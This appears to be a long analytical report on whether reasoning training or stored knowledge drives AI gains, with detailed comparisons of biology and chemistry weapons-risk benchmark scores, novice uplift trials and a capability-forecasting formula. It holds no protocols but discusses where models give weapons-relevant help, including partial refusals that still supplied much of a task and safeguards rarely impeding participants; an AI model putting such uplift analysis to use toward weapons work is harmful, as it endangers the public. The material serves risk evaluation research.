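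Rewards are also an inefficient way to teach a model a fact it doesn't know. A model guessing at random among 73,000 dates would need 73,000 attempts, on average, to earn its first reward. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a personal blog post by bledden, reports the same pattern in 60 small training runs on memorising a random value. Models that were shown the value learned it after a few examples, however large the range of possible values, while models given right-or-wrong feedback needed more attempts as the range grew.

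If a model already gives the right date in one of 20 attempts, though, training soon has a correct answer to reinforce. Reinforcement learning on factual questions should therefore help with facts a model has stored but rarely recalls, and do little for facts it never stored. This fits Ma and Hewitt's results, where such training added almost ten points on trivia but well under one point on SimpleQA's more obscure questions.

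Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of how little new information is necessary in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to adjust just 13 numbers, which controlled a fixed pattern of changes throughout the model. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, enough to store about 13 birth dates, so the gain can't consist of new facts. With the same number of adjustable parameters, imitation training reached only 83% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, while reinforcement learning reached 91%.

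It is unclear how much of the GSM8K score came from training, because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The discrepancy could change the six-test average by only about two points. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the pre-training data for Qwen models may have included similar problems. If so, 13 numbers might be enough only because the model had already learned nearly everything it needed.

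The one-bit limit applies only to information from the reward. A model could also learn a fact from a problem by copying it into reasoning that earns a reward. Developers often add imitation training, which can also teach the model facts.

Researchers could test the whole account by training a model on mathematics alone, with rewards for correct answers, and checking whether it could then complete chemistry passages that it previously could not. If it could, the account would be wrong. Li and colleagues ran the closest existing test and found almost no change in two models' scientific knowledge after mathematics training, but they used imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

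### How many facts a model can store

If reasoning training adds few facts, most of a model's knowledge must come from pre-training. The model's size limits how much it can keep. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit by inventing up to 20 million people, each with a random birth date, birthplace, university, field of study and employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits a model needed to store them. They then trained models of many sizes from scratch and worked out how many bits each had learned.

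The models stored about two bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, often in different wordings, and about one bit if it appeared 100 times. The five attributes of each invented person take about 47 bits, so at two bits per parameter a model needs roughly 24 parameters per person, plus a few for the name. By this estimate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li think is more than the content of English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. It is also more than 2,600 times the most information that DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have received from its rewards.

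Later studies also found that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but they measured different amounts per parameter. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random strings and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. The capacity per parameter therefore depends on the material and the training.

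These were small models trained on artificial data. Li tested the idea on 93 released models with known sizes and found that each tenfold increase in parameters raised scores by about 16 points on questions about facts of varying obscurity. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the total number of parameters predicted recall better than the number in use. Allen-Zhu and Li had similarly found that ordinary models stored only 1.3 times as much as models that used 8.8% of their parameters at a time.

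Li also checked whether newer models store more facts at the same size. According to one much-discussed estimate, the number of parameters needed for a given level of general ability halves every three and a half months. If that held for facts, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 points a year. They rose by about 1.6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This matches the usual account's prediction that small models catch up on reasoning but not on recall.

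However, the link between size and recall is partly built into Li's test. Li used six reference models of increasing size to sort the questions by difficulty, and dropped about 15% of the questions because a smaller model had succeeded where a larger one had failed. The flat trend over time may also be misleading, because newer models may decline to answer more often, which would hide some of their knowledge.

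Capacity alone can't explain the poor recall of small reasoning models. At two bits per parameter, gpt-oss-120b would have room for about 240 billion bits, yet it answered only about 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions. How often a fact appears in the training text probably matters more. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, useful facts made up an eighth of the training text and the rest was junk. A model trained on each useful fact 100 times stored about 20 times less useful material than it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, it stored only 1.3 times less. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. So a detail from a single laboratory's protocol may be hard to store however large the model is.

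The storage explanation would be hard to defend if a small model recalled rare facts as well as one a hundred times larger, even though those facts appeared no more often in its training data. A steady rise in recall at a fixed model size, after accounting for refusals, would also count against it.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

If rewards add so little information, reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the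 Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine points at 128 attempts.

Training can raise a model's single-attempt score while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5% of its attempts. Its single-attempt score is 5%, but with 128 attempts at each problem it solves almost all of them at least once. If training raises its success rate to 60% on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20, its single-attempt score rises to 48%, but it can never solve more than 80 of the problems. Yue and colleagues saw something similar during one training run, in which the single-attempt score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score with 256 attempts fell.

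Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's reasoning on 25 hard word problems it had occasionally solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. In a second check, which covered only two problems, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and found these solutions typical of what the base model was already likely to write.

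By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned methods the base model lacked. Findings from the small imitation-trained models used in many of the science experiments may therefore not apply to models trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to the methods of the time. Their models had at most 32 billion parameters, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposing view that reinforcement learning can go beyond the base model if the training follows a curriculum, which usually presents easier problems before harder ones. This could plausibly help because a model that never solves a hard problem never earns a reward for it,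 and practice on easier problems may raise its success rate enough for learning to begin.

The two sides may disagree less than they appear to, because greater reliability on each step can amount to a new ability on a long task. If training raises the success rate per step from 50% to 95% on a 30-step task, the base model would complete the task about once in a billion attempts and the trained model about once in five. Yue and colleagues would find no new skill in any single step, but the base model could not complete the task with any practical amount of sampling. Their benchmarks used problems short enough for base models to solve within about a thousand attempts.

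Refuting the reliability view would require problems that a model solves regularly after reinforcement learning but that the base model fails in many thousands of attempts, even when researchers split the problems into steps and test each step separately. The opposing view would look weak if base models kept catching up with the trained models on long tasks as well as short ones.

### Why training on mathematics helps elsewhere

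Reinforcement learning on mathematics often improves scores in other subjects, which is surprising if it teaches neither new facts nor new methods. To find the reason, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, trained two copies of the same base model on the same mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and one by imitation. They then broke each model's internal activity into recurring patterns, called features, and matched the features across the base model and the two trained copies.

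Imitation created many new features and removed many old ones, whereas reinforcement learning kept most of the base model's features and changed how strongly they were active. The method that kept more features also produced better scores. On SciQ, a set of school science questions, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 78.5% to 89.5% with reinforcement learning and fell to 51.8% with imitation.

Shi and colleagues next examined questions that the reinforcement-trained model got right and the base model got wrong. A small set of features (50 in Qwen3-4B and 16 in Qwen2.5-7B) was more active in the trained model on all five non-mathematical tests. Switching these features off made the trained models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Turning them up in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers. Shi and colleagues conclude that the base models already had the necessary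 knowledge but didn't use it.

The second experiment is less convincing than the first. The base models had got all of these questions wrong, so any disturbance that made them choose differently would correct some answers. On a four-option question, a random switch to one of the other three options would be right a third of the time, and several of the reported gains are no larger than that. Some of the samples were probably also tiny. The SciQ results for Qwen2.5-7B, 44.4% and 55.6%, are what four and five correct answers out of nine would give.

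Part of the improvement in other subjects may also come from learning the expected answer format. Qwen3-4B's largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, from 20.1% to 50.5%. Guessing would score 20% on its five-option questions, so the base model may not have been answering in the expected way. Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 77.6% on the same test, gained nothing. On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions that rely heavily on specialist knowledge, the two models gained only 1.0 and 2.4 points.

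Shi and colleagues' explanation would fail if changing the same number of randomly chosen features had similar effects. It would also be in doubt if turning up the original features helped equally with facts the base model had encoded and facts it hadn't, because better use of stored knowledge should help only with the encoded facts.

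## Results on biology and chemistry tests used to assess weapons risk

Developers and outside evaluators rely on a few tests to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Some mostly measure factual recall, while others require working out why an experiment failed. Reasoning training is usually thought to improve problem-solving more than recall, so reasoning models should have gained more on the tests about failed experiments. The biology results fit that prediction, the chemistry results fit it less well, and the scores of models released in 2026 show no consistent pattern.

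### What the tests ask for

| Test | Questions | Format | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 1,273 | Multiple choice | 60.5% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 408 | Multiple choice | 43.3% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | Multiple choice | 79.0% |
| BioLP-Bench | 800 | Written answer | 38.4% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | Select every correct statement | 22.1% |
| World Class Bio | 96 | Written answer | |

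Of these tests, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) comes closest to measuring recall. Its questions cover background knowledge related to weapons, and its developers removed the most sensitive material before release. The expert scores come from only two specialists in each subject, who worked without outside resources, so beating those scores is weaker evidence of expert-level knowledge than it may seem.

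ProtocolQA is the section of LAB-Bench on laboratory protocols. Each question presents a published protocol with an error added, describes the poor result, and asks how to fix it. In one sample question, a step that copies genetic material yields too little of it, and the options include changing the amount of a reagent or a drying time. The solver has to remember the normal amount or time, then work back from the result to the step that could have caused it. BioLP-Bench is similar but has no answer options, and it mainly tests the ability to distinguish changes that ruin the experiment from changes that make no difference.

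The Virology Capabilities Test also covers troubleshooting, often with images, and draws on practical knowledge that is hard to find online. It belongs to SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks. The solver gets credit only for picking out all the correct statements from a list.

That scoring rule complicates any comparison with WMDP. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 80% of the time, independently, will get 33% of the questions right. If better recall raises its accuracy to 88% per statement, its score rises to 53%. The same improvement would raise its score much less on a test with one answer per question, so a large rise on the virology test isn't by itself evidence of better reasoning.

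The questions in World Class Bio cover specialised biology that only a few experts know, and a grader checks each written answer against lists of points it must and must not contain. Some questions involve designing experiments or drawing inferences from one species to another, although SecureBio presents the test as one of rare knowledge.

### Reasoning and conventional models on the same tests

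Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has the fullest set of comparisons and covers 18 models. Five pairs are useful here. Two compare a conventional model with a separate reasoning model from the same family, and the other three compare the same model with thinking off and on. The table gives the gain in percentage points, with the gain in log-odds in brackets.

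| Comparison | WMDP, biology | WMDP, chemistry | BioLP-Bench | ProtocolQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 (0.15) | 1.7 (0.10) | 9.5 (0.72) | 28.8 (1.28) |
| Qwen2.5-32B to QwQ-32B | 1.5 (0.10) | 9.8 (0.43) | 13.6 (1.15) | 21.3 (0.87) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off to on | 0.8 (0.07) | 3.0 (0.16) | 2.3 (0.11) | 10.2 (0.47) |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off to on | 1.6 (0.09) | 7.1 (0.29) | 3.1 (0.33) | 23.2 (0.98) |
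| Qwen3-32B, thinking off to on | 0.5 (0.04) | 6.9 (0.30) | 3.5 (0.25) | 16.7 (0.68) |

Scores on WMDP biology, the knowledge test, rose by less than two points in every pair, while ProtocolQA scores rose by at least ten. Most of the conventional models already scored above 80% on WMDP biology, which left little room for improvement, but the difference is just as clear when the gains are measured in log-odds.

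The chemistry results are less clear-cut. All three models gained more points on WMDP chemistry than on BioLP-Bench when thinking was turned on. Thinking may have helped them recall chemistry, as it did with facts from Wikipedia, or some of the chemistry questions may need a calculation. Nobody has sorted the questions to check which explanation is right.

BioLP-Bench scores rose a lot only in the first two pairs. Reasoning training may improve a model's ability to find faults, and the model may keep that ability even with thinking off. Alternatively, the reasoning models may have had newer training data. Either way, the choice of model mattered more than whether thinking was on. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 44.6% with thinking off, more than twice DeepSeek-R1's 20.9% and almost level with o4-mini's 45.1%, the highest score.

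The ProtocolQA gains are large but imprecise, because the test is short and each model took it once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain of 10.2 points is a difference of 11 questions. Some of the gain could also come from a greater willingness to answer, since ProtocolQA lets models choose "not enough information", which earns no credit when another option is right. Qwen2.5-7B scored only 2.9% on LAB-Bench's database questions, far below chance, presumably because it kept choosing a similar option. Shanghai AI Lab also limited conventional models, but not reasoning models, to 4,096 tokens per response, and this limit may have cut off a few of the conventional models' long answers.

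Facts may still matter a good deal in troubleshooting, even if reasoning improves troubleshooting scores more than recall scores. In the KRUX experiments, supplying two small models with facts raised their LAB-Bench scores more than reasoning training did.

The gains are hard to predict from a description of the task. In two further tests, models judge whether a protein or a small molecule is toxic. Turning thinking on raised Qwen3-8B's score from 47.1% to 84.7% on proteins but only from 55.6% to 57.4% on small molecules. Across the five pairs, the gains ranged from 6 to 38 points for proteins and from −1 to 8 for small molecules. One guess is that a protein's name or sequence offers clues that a model can reason from.

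### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI (2024) published the first comparison of this kind in the system card for o1, the safety report released with the model. OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o on many of its risk tests.

| Test | Gain of o1 over GPT-4o, in points |
|---|---|
| Nuclear engineering knowledge, multiple choice | 20 |
| Virology troubleshooting, single choice | 18 |
| BioLP-Bench | 13–14 |
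| Unwritten laboratory know-how, written answers | at least 11 |
| SimpleQA | 9 |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 8 |

The order of these gains doesn't fit the usual account, in which reasoning helps problem-solving more than recall. The largest gain was on what OpenAI describes as a knowledge test, and o1 gained slightly more on the recall test SimpleQA than on finding the fault in a protocol. However, the nuclear questions include reactor physics, which may need calculation. OpenAI also ran WMDP but left the results out of the system card, so the most direct comparison is missing.

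ProtocolQA scores rose by only 8 points when OpenAI asked for written answers, compared with 10 to 29 points in Shanghai AI Lab's multiple-choice version. The two labs tested different models, so the answer format may not explain the gap. But thinking may help most when a model has a short list of possible answers to check, which an attacker with a failed experiment wouldn't have.

Format has a large effect on the virology scores too. OpenAI tested o1 on 350 SecureBio questions with one correct answer each, and it scored 59%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that collects published results, lists o1 at 35% on the Virology Capabilities Test and GPT-4.5, a conventional model released almost three months later, at 28%. The reasoning model scored seven points higher, although GPT-4.5 had probably used more training compute. Both scores on this test are above the average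 for human virologists.

OpenAI concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It didn't think o1 enabled non-experts to create one, because they would lack the laboratory skills.

### SecureBio's tests of newer models

SecureBio had early access to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off. The model scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a record at the time, and did better than every human expert who had taken it. The best score a year earlier was o3's 43.8%, according to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. On World Class Bio, however, GPT-5.5 scored 53.2%, below GPT-5.2 (56.2%), GPT-5.4 (57.2%) and GPT-5.2 Pro (63.2%).

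Refusals make it hard to tell whether GPT-5.5 had become better at solving problems and worse at recalling rare facts, as it first appears. The three earlier models each refused about 16% of the World Class Bio questions, and SecureBio calculated their scores from the questions they answered. If GPT-5.4 had answered the rest and got fewer than about a third of them right, it would have scored lower than GPT-5.5 on the whole test. For GPT-5.2 the threshold is about 37%. (This ignores the 4.9% of questions that GPT-5.5 refused.) Only GPT-5.2 Pro has a lead that refusals can't easily explain, and its score has a margin of error of 3.8 points.

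Counting every refusal as a wrong answer instead is a worse way to measure ability. It would give GPT-5.4 a score of 48%, though the model may well have been able to answer many of the questions it refused. Neither method works when refusals are very common. For example, Claude Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5 on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers a few high-concern pathogens, but refused more than 90% of the questions.

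Refusals can also be partial. On some computer-based design tasks, GPT-5.5 refused to help but then supplied much of what the task required, sometimes as a "safer" alternative. Counting refusals would therefore overstate how much it withheld.

The next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reversed the pattern. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows the largest gain over GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%. On the virology test, it scored about 54%, only two points above GPT-5.5. SecureBio puts the World Class Bio gain at about nine points, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5, not the 53.2% from April. The April figure came from a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, so the finished model may have done better. If so, much of the apparent decline in rare knowledge was absent from the model OpenAI released.

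In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the virology test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. It did equally well on a revised version that is harder to answer by shortcuts, which is some evidence that the rise is real. But it scored lower on World Class Bio and on a test of general molecular biology methods. The safeguards seem to have had little effect on the virology result, since four variants that differed in their safeguards, including one with none, all scored between 59% and 62%.

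So rare knowledge and troubleshooting have improved in alternate releases, and extrapolating from any one release would have given a wrong forecast for the next. As with the AA-Omniscience records, comparing these releases reveals little about the effect of reasoning training itself, because all of the models are reasoning models.

### What a failed test can rule out

Google used multiple-choice tests to assess Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 because it assumed that a model that can't answer such questions properly is less likely to be able to cause severe harm. The questions cover information that a malicious user would need, but having that information isn't enough to cause harm, so a high score calls for further testing.

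This logic is sound, but it applies only to models that fail, and hardly any fail the knowledge tests. Even Qwen2.5-7B, a small conventional model, scored 73.5% on WMDP biology in Shanghai AI Lab's tests, 13 points above the two experts, so passing the test can't rule out risk from stronger models.

Uneven gains also make it easy to mistake a flat score for a low one. DeepSeek's conventional and reasoning models scored within two points of each other on WMDP biology, but on ProtocolQA the conventional model scored 48% and the reasoning model 77%. An evaluator who used only WMDP would have concluded that little had changed. Google's assumption doesn't support that conclusion, because it applies to models that lack the knowledge, not to models that already have it and are learning to use it.

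The assumption also depends on how a user could get a missing fact. Most of these tests are closed-book, but a user can paste in a paper, and many models can search the web. A model that fails to recall a fact may still use it well once someone supplies it, and reasoning training makes that more likely. Failing a closed-book knowledge test is therefore weaker evidence of low risk than it was when models reasoned poorly.

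A test that needs both recall and reasoning is a better screen for weapons risk. A model that lacks either one fails, so a low score on the virology test is informative even for a model that does well on WMDP. But a low score can quickly stop being reassuring if the model lacks only the ability that improves faster.

Google tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, ProtocolQA and a virology set, and it beat Google's earlier models on all of them. Specialists also judged its written answers on biological, radiological and nuclear topics. They found many of the answers detailed and accurate, but the model didn't consistently get a user through all the key steps. Google concluded that the model was below the company's threshold for serious assistance.

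### Novices with and without access to models

A model's high score matters for weapons risk only if people can make use of the model's abilities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, which is how much more people can do with a model than without one. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six tests, using the web alone for some tasks and the web plus several models for others. Another 47 people, with scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, mostly did one longer computer-based task each, with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

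Zhang and colleagues report that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices' accuracy rose from 5.1% to 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. On the human pathogen test, it rose from 10.4% to 41.3%, compared with 31.0% for experts. Experts were still more accurate in general molecular biology, scoring 32.5% to the assisted novices' 25.3%.

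On some tests, novices who used models scored lower than a model working alone. A model alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology test, almost twice the score of the assisted novices. On LAB-Bench, a model alone scored 60.5% and assisted novices scored 42.2%. This may be because novices who can't judge an answer sometimes reject a correct one. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On the human pathogen test, though, assisted novices matched the average model. On Humanity's Last Exam they beat the best model, 27.8% to 21.1%, but a few of them had found the questions posted online.

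A model's score is a rough guide to what a novice can do with it, and in this study it was usually too high. The gap between the model's score and the novice's may shrink as people get used to working with models, or if they learn to trust them more.

The one clear exception to the uplift was a long virology design task in which Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper that the task depended on. Participants without models scored 58.2% and those with models 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding the right information, because models that helped mainly with reasoning should still have helped people apply the paper. However, this is only one task, the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and the models sometimes refused to help.

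Other evidence in the study suggests that the models helped with reasoning. An automated analysis of participants' responses found that access to models increased the correction of major errors by 37 percentage points, with a wide confidence interval (6 to 67). But participants most often said the most useful help was explaining concepts (35%) or retrieving information (25%), and only 12% named detecting errors.

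The study can't show how much reasoning training contributed, because no group had access only to conventional models. A future trial could easily add such a group, which would show whether users benefit from the gains on ProtocolQA. The study also involved no laboratory work. Its results suggest that safeguards did little to limit the uplift, since 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past them.

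### How far the tests are from real risk

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the biological risk tests of eight AI developers for Epoch AI. They conclude, much as Google does, that a model's poor results are a good sign but good results are highly ambiguous. They consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative than the others. They think WMDP resembles a science quiz, perhaps because its makers wanted it for research on removing hazardous knowledge from models. ProtocolQA relies on artificial errors in public protocols, and a real attacker could just look up the correct version.

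If they are right, the evidence that reasoning raises scores more on some tests than on others is weakest for the tests that matter most. ProtocolQA shows the largest gains from reasoning, but it is one of the tests they trust less. For the virology test, which they trust more, the only paired results compare models that also differ in other ways, such as o1 with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5.

Ho and Berg also respond to sceptics who doubt that language models add much to the risk. These sceptics argue that laboratory work needs manual skill that nobody can learn from text, and equipment that is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. None of the tests in this section measures either obstacle. Ho and Berg suspect that the sceptics exaggerate the importance of manual skill, and they note that many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence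 that models can enable amateurs to make such weapons, but that the possibility is hard to rule out, so they thought Anthropic was largely right to add stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), of RAND, a research organisation that advises on public policy, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that inadequate benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses, and argue that much of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They also questioned three models about a demanding virology procedure and judged the guidance accurate.

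All three were conventional models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet). If Brent and McKelvey are right, models could already give dangerous help before reasoning training became common, and the later gains in troubleshooting add to that. But accurate guidance doesn't show that a novice could carry it out, which Ho and Berg want to test in physical trials.

Anthropic's small amount of laboratory evidence is hard to interpret. *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 trial in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The trial found no sign of uplift, but even the people without Claude did surprisingly well, which left little room for a model to help. Their performance also suggests that manual skill may be less of a barrier than sceptics think.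 With only eight people and easy procedures, the trial is weak evidence both for the absence of uplift and for the view that manual skill matters less.

In Anthropic's written trials, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical mistakes than those with only the internet. A similarly designed experiment in 2023 found no significant difference. Reasoning training became common between the two experiments, but models also gained a lot of knowledge in that time, so the change in results can't be attributed to either alone.

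Evaluators have started to add tests that look more like research. The older tests remain in use, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes written ProtocolQA questions, virology troubleshooting and a test of biorisk knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, an exploratory test that OpenAI added for GPT-6.2. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the results will support the hypothesis. The results come from seven academics who haven't shared them publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. That removes one of the main doubts about the other tests, but 21 results are too few to distinguish reliably between two similar models.

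## Forecasting hazardous capability when reasoning and knowledge grow at different rates

A forecast of when a model could help with a dangerous task has to combine what the model knows with how well it reasons, and the two improve at different speeds. The formula for compounding steps, *r*ⁿ, covers only the reasoning, but it is easy to extend. Suppose a task needs *k* facts and *n* steps. The model has each fact with probability *a* and gets each step right with probability *r*, and all of these are independent. Its chance of completing the task is then

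$$P = a^k r^n.$$

The table applies this to three invented tasks. In every row *r* starts at 0.90, and an improvement raises *a* or *r* to 0.98.

| Task | Start | Only reasoning improves | Only knowledge improves | Both improve | Perfect reasoning, same knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 facts (*a* = 0.90), 10 steps | 21% | 48% | 32% | 74% | 59% |
| 10 facts (*a* = 0.90), 5 steps | 21% | 32% | 48% | 74% | 35% |
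| 5 facts (*a* = 0.50), 10 steps | 1% | 3% | 32% | 74% | 3% |

On the first task, better reasoning helps more than better knowledge because there are twice as many reasoning steps as facts. Even with perfect reasoning, the chance of success would be only 59%, because the model would lack at least one of the five facts the rest of the time.

Search tools or documents can lift that ceiling. If a search finds a missing fact with probability *s*, the chance of having the fact becomes

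$$a' = a + (1-a)s.$$

A search that finds 80% of missing facts would raise *a* from 0.90 to 0.98 and the ceiling from 59% to 90%. On the third task it would raise the ceiling from 3% to 59%.

The effects of the two kinds of improvement also multiply. On the first task, better knowledge adds 11 points if the model reasons at the old level (from 21% to 32%), but 26 points if its reasoning has improved (from 48% to 74%). A newly published fact can therefore make more difference as models get better at reasoning.

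The formula gives rough answers at best. A model that knows one detail of a technique probably knows others, and if the five facts were always known or unknown together, the ceiling on the first task would be 90% instead of 59%. Small errors in *r* also change the result a lot. A model that gets 98 of 100 test steps right could easily have a true rate of 96%, which would cut the 48% to 39%. And *P* isn't the probability of an attack, which would also depend on intent, materials, manual skill and safeguards.

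### What a knowledge test misses

An evaluator who tested only knowledge on the first task would measure 90% before and after the reasoning improved, and would miss that the chance of success had more than doubled. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 come close to this pattern, since their scores are nearly identical on WMDP biology but very different on ProtocolQA.

Reasoning training changes *a* as well as *r*, because thinking helps a model recall facts it has stored. GPT-5 recalled 62% of the WikiProfile facts with thinking off and 84% with it on. For a task that needed five such facts, the chance of recalling all of them would rise from 9% to 42%, without the model storing anything new. An evaluator would detect this gain only by running the knowledge test with thinking on.

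Success rates can therefore rise sharply between two versions of a model with the same parameter count and pre-training data. A forecast based only on model size, or only on closed-book recall with thinking off, would not predict this rise.

General reasoning scores may give some warning of hazardous capability. Developers publish them for almost every release, whereas weapons-related tests are few and short, and refusals often distort their results. If a model already has most of the facts a task needs, a sharp rise in its mathematics or programming scores is a reason to repeat the biology and chemistry tests soon. Scores on those tests may not have risen by the same amount, because transfer from mathematics to other subjects varies so much.

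Testing a model with expert help may also give warning of hazardous capability. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, asked 12 people with graduate training in biology to assess a biological threat that specialists had identified but not yet published. The ten who could use the conventional model Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 28.5 points out of 100, and the two who had only the web averaged 43.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. Esvelt, who already knew the answer, then questioned the same model while trying not to reveal it, and the model's summary scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 5 with the same kind of guidance.

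Sonnet seems to have had the necessary knowledge, but people who didn't know what to look for couldn't elicit it. Esvelt suggests that models pass through stages, from failing even when an informed expert guides them to helping an unskilled user, so success with an informed expert could warn that a later model will need less guidance. But this is a case study of one threat, and Esvelt acknowledges that the questions may have given the model hints and that a new model could skip a stage.

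### Tasks where knowledge is the limit

On the opposing view, models still lack much of the specialist knowledge that hazardous work requires, so better reasoning helps little. In the table's third task, for example, the model has only half the facts. Raising *r* to 0.98 increases its chance of success from 1% to 3%, and perfect reasoning would add almost nothing more.

AA-Omniscience, the closed-book test of specialist facts, suggests how low *a* could be. GPT-5 got 39% of its questions right in November 2025. If a task needed five facts of that difficulty, GPT-5 would know all five only 0.9% of the time. By the same calculation, Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 67% on the original questions, would know them all 14% of the time. Better recall alone raised this ceiling on success about fifteenfold in less than a year. A forecaster who treated knowledge as fixed would have missed this increase,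 just as one who relied only on a knowledge test would miss improvements in reasoning.

These ceilings are probably too low for most real tasks, which also need easier facts and let the user search the web.

Which view is right depends on the task. Better reasoning should matter most when:

- published documents contain the facts, and the difficulty lies in applying them in the right order
- the task has many dependent steps
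- an intermediate result shows whether a step has worked

Missing knowledge should matter most when success depends on details that few people know or that nobody has written down. The same applies when a user asks the model a few questions and never learns whether the answers were right, because the user can't tell which fact is missing.

The boundary moves as reasoning improves, because someone with a laboratory can sometimes replace a missing fact with an experiment. A researcher who doesn't know how long to incubate a culture can test several durations. If working out a missing fact took five extra steps, a model would recover it 59% of the time with *r* at 0.90 and 90% of the time with *r* at 0.98. Experiments take time and materials, though, and a failed one may reveal little.

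### How forecasts of general progress have fared

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a convenient record for checking forecasts. According to Epoch AI, it combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using the scores of models tested on several of the same benchmarks to estimate which benchmarks are harder. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

Since OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, the record score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for conventional models, according to Epoch AI. On the day of that release, the trend line for reasoning models was already almost 5 points above the line for conventional models, which is about nine months of progress at the older rate. No conventional model beat the score of o1-mini, a small model in that release, until GPT-4.5 more than five months later.

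Extending the older trend to November 2026 would have given a predicted record of about 146. The actual record was 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The 28-point difference equals two years of progress at the newer rate.

The newer trend has done much better. Epoch fitted it to models that set a record on release, the last from June 2026, and calculated a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90% of the time. For 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the trend implied a score of about 168, with a range of about 164 to 174. The model's actual score was at the top of that range.

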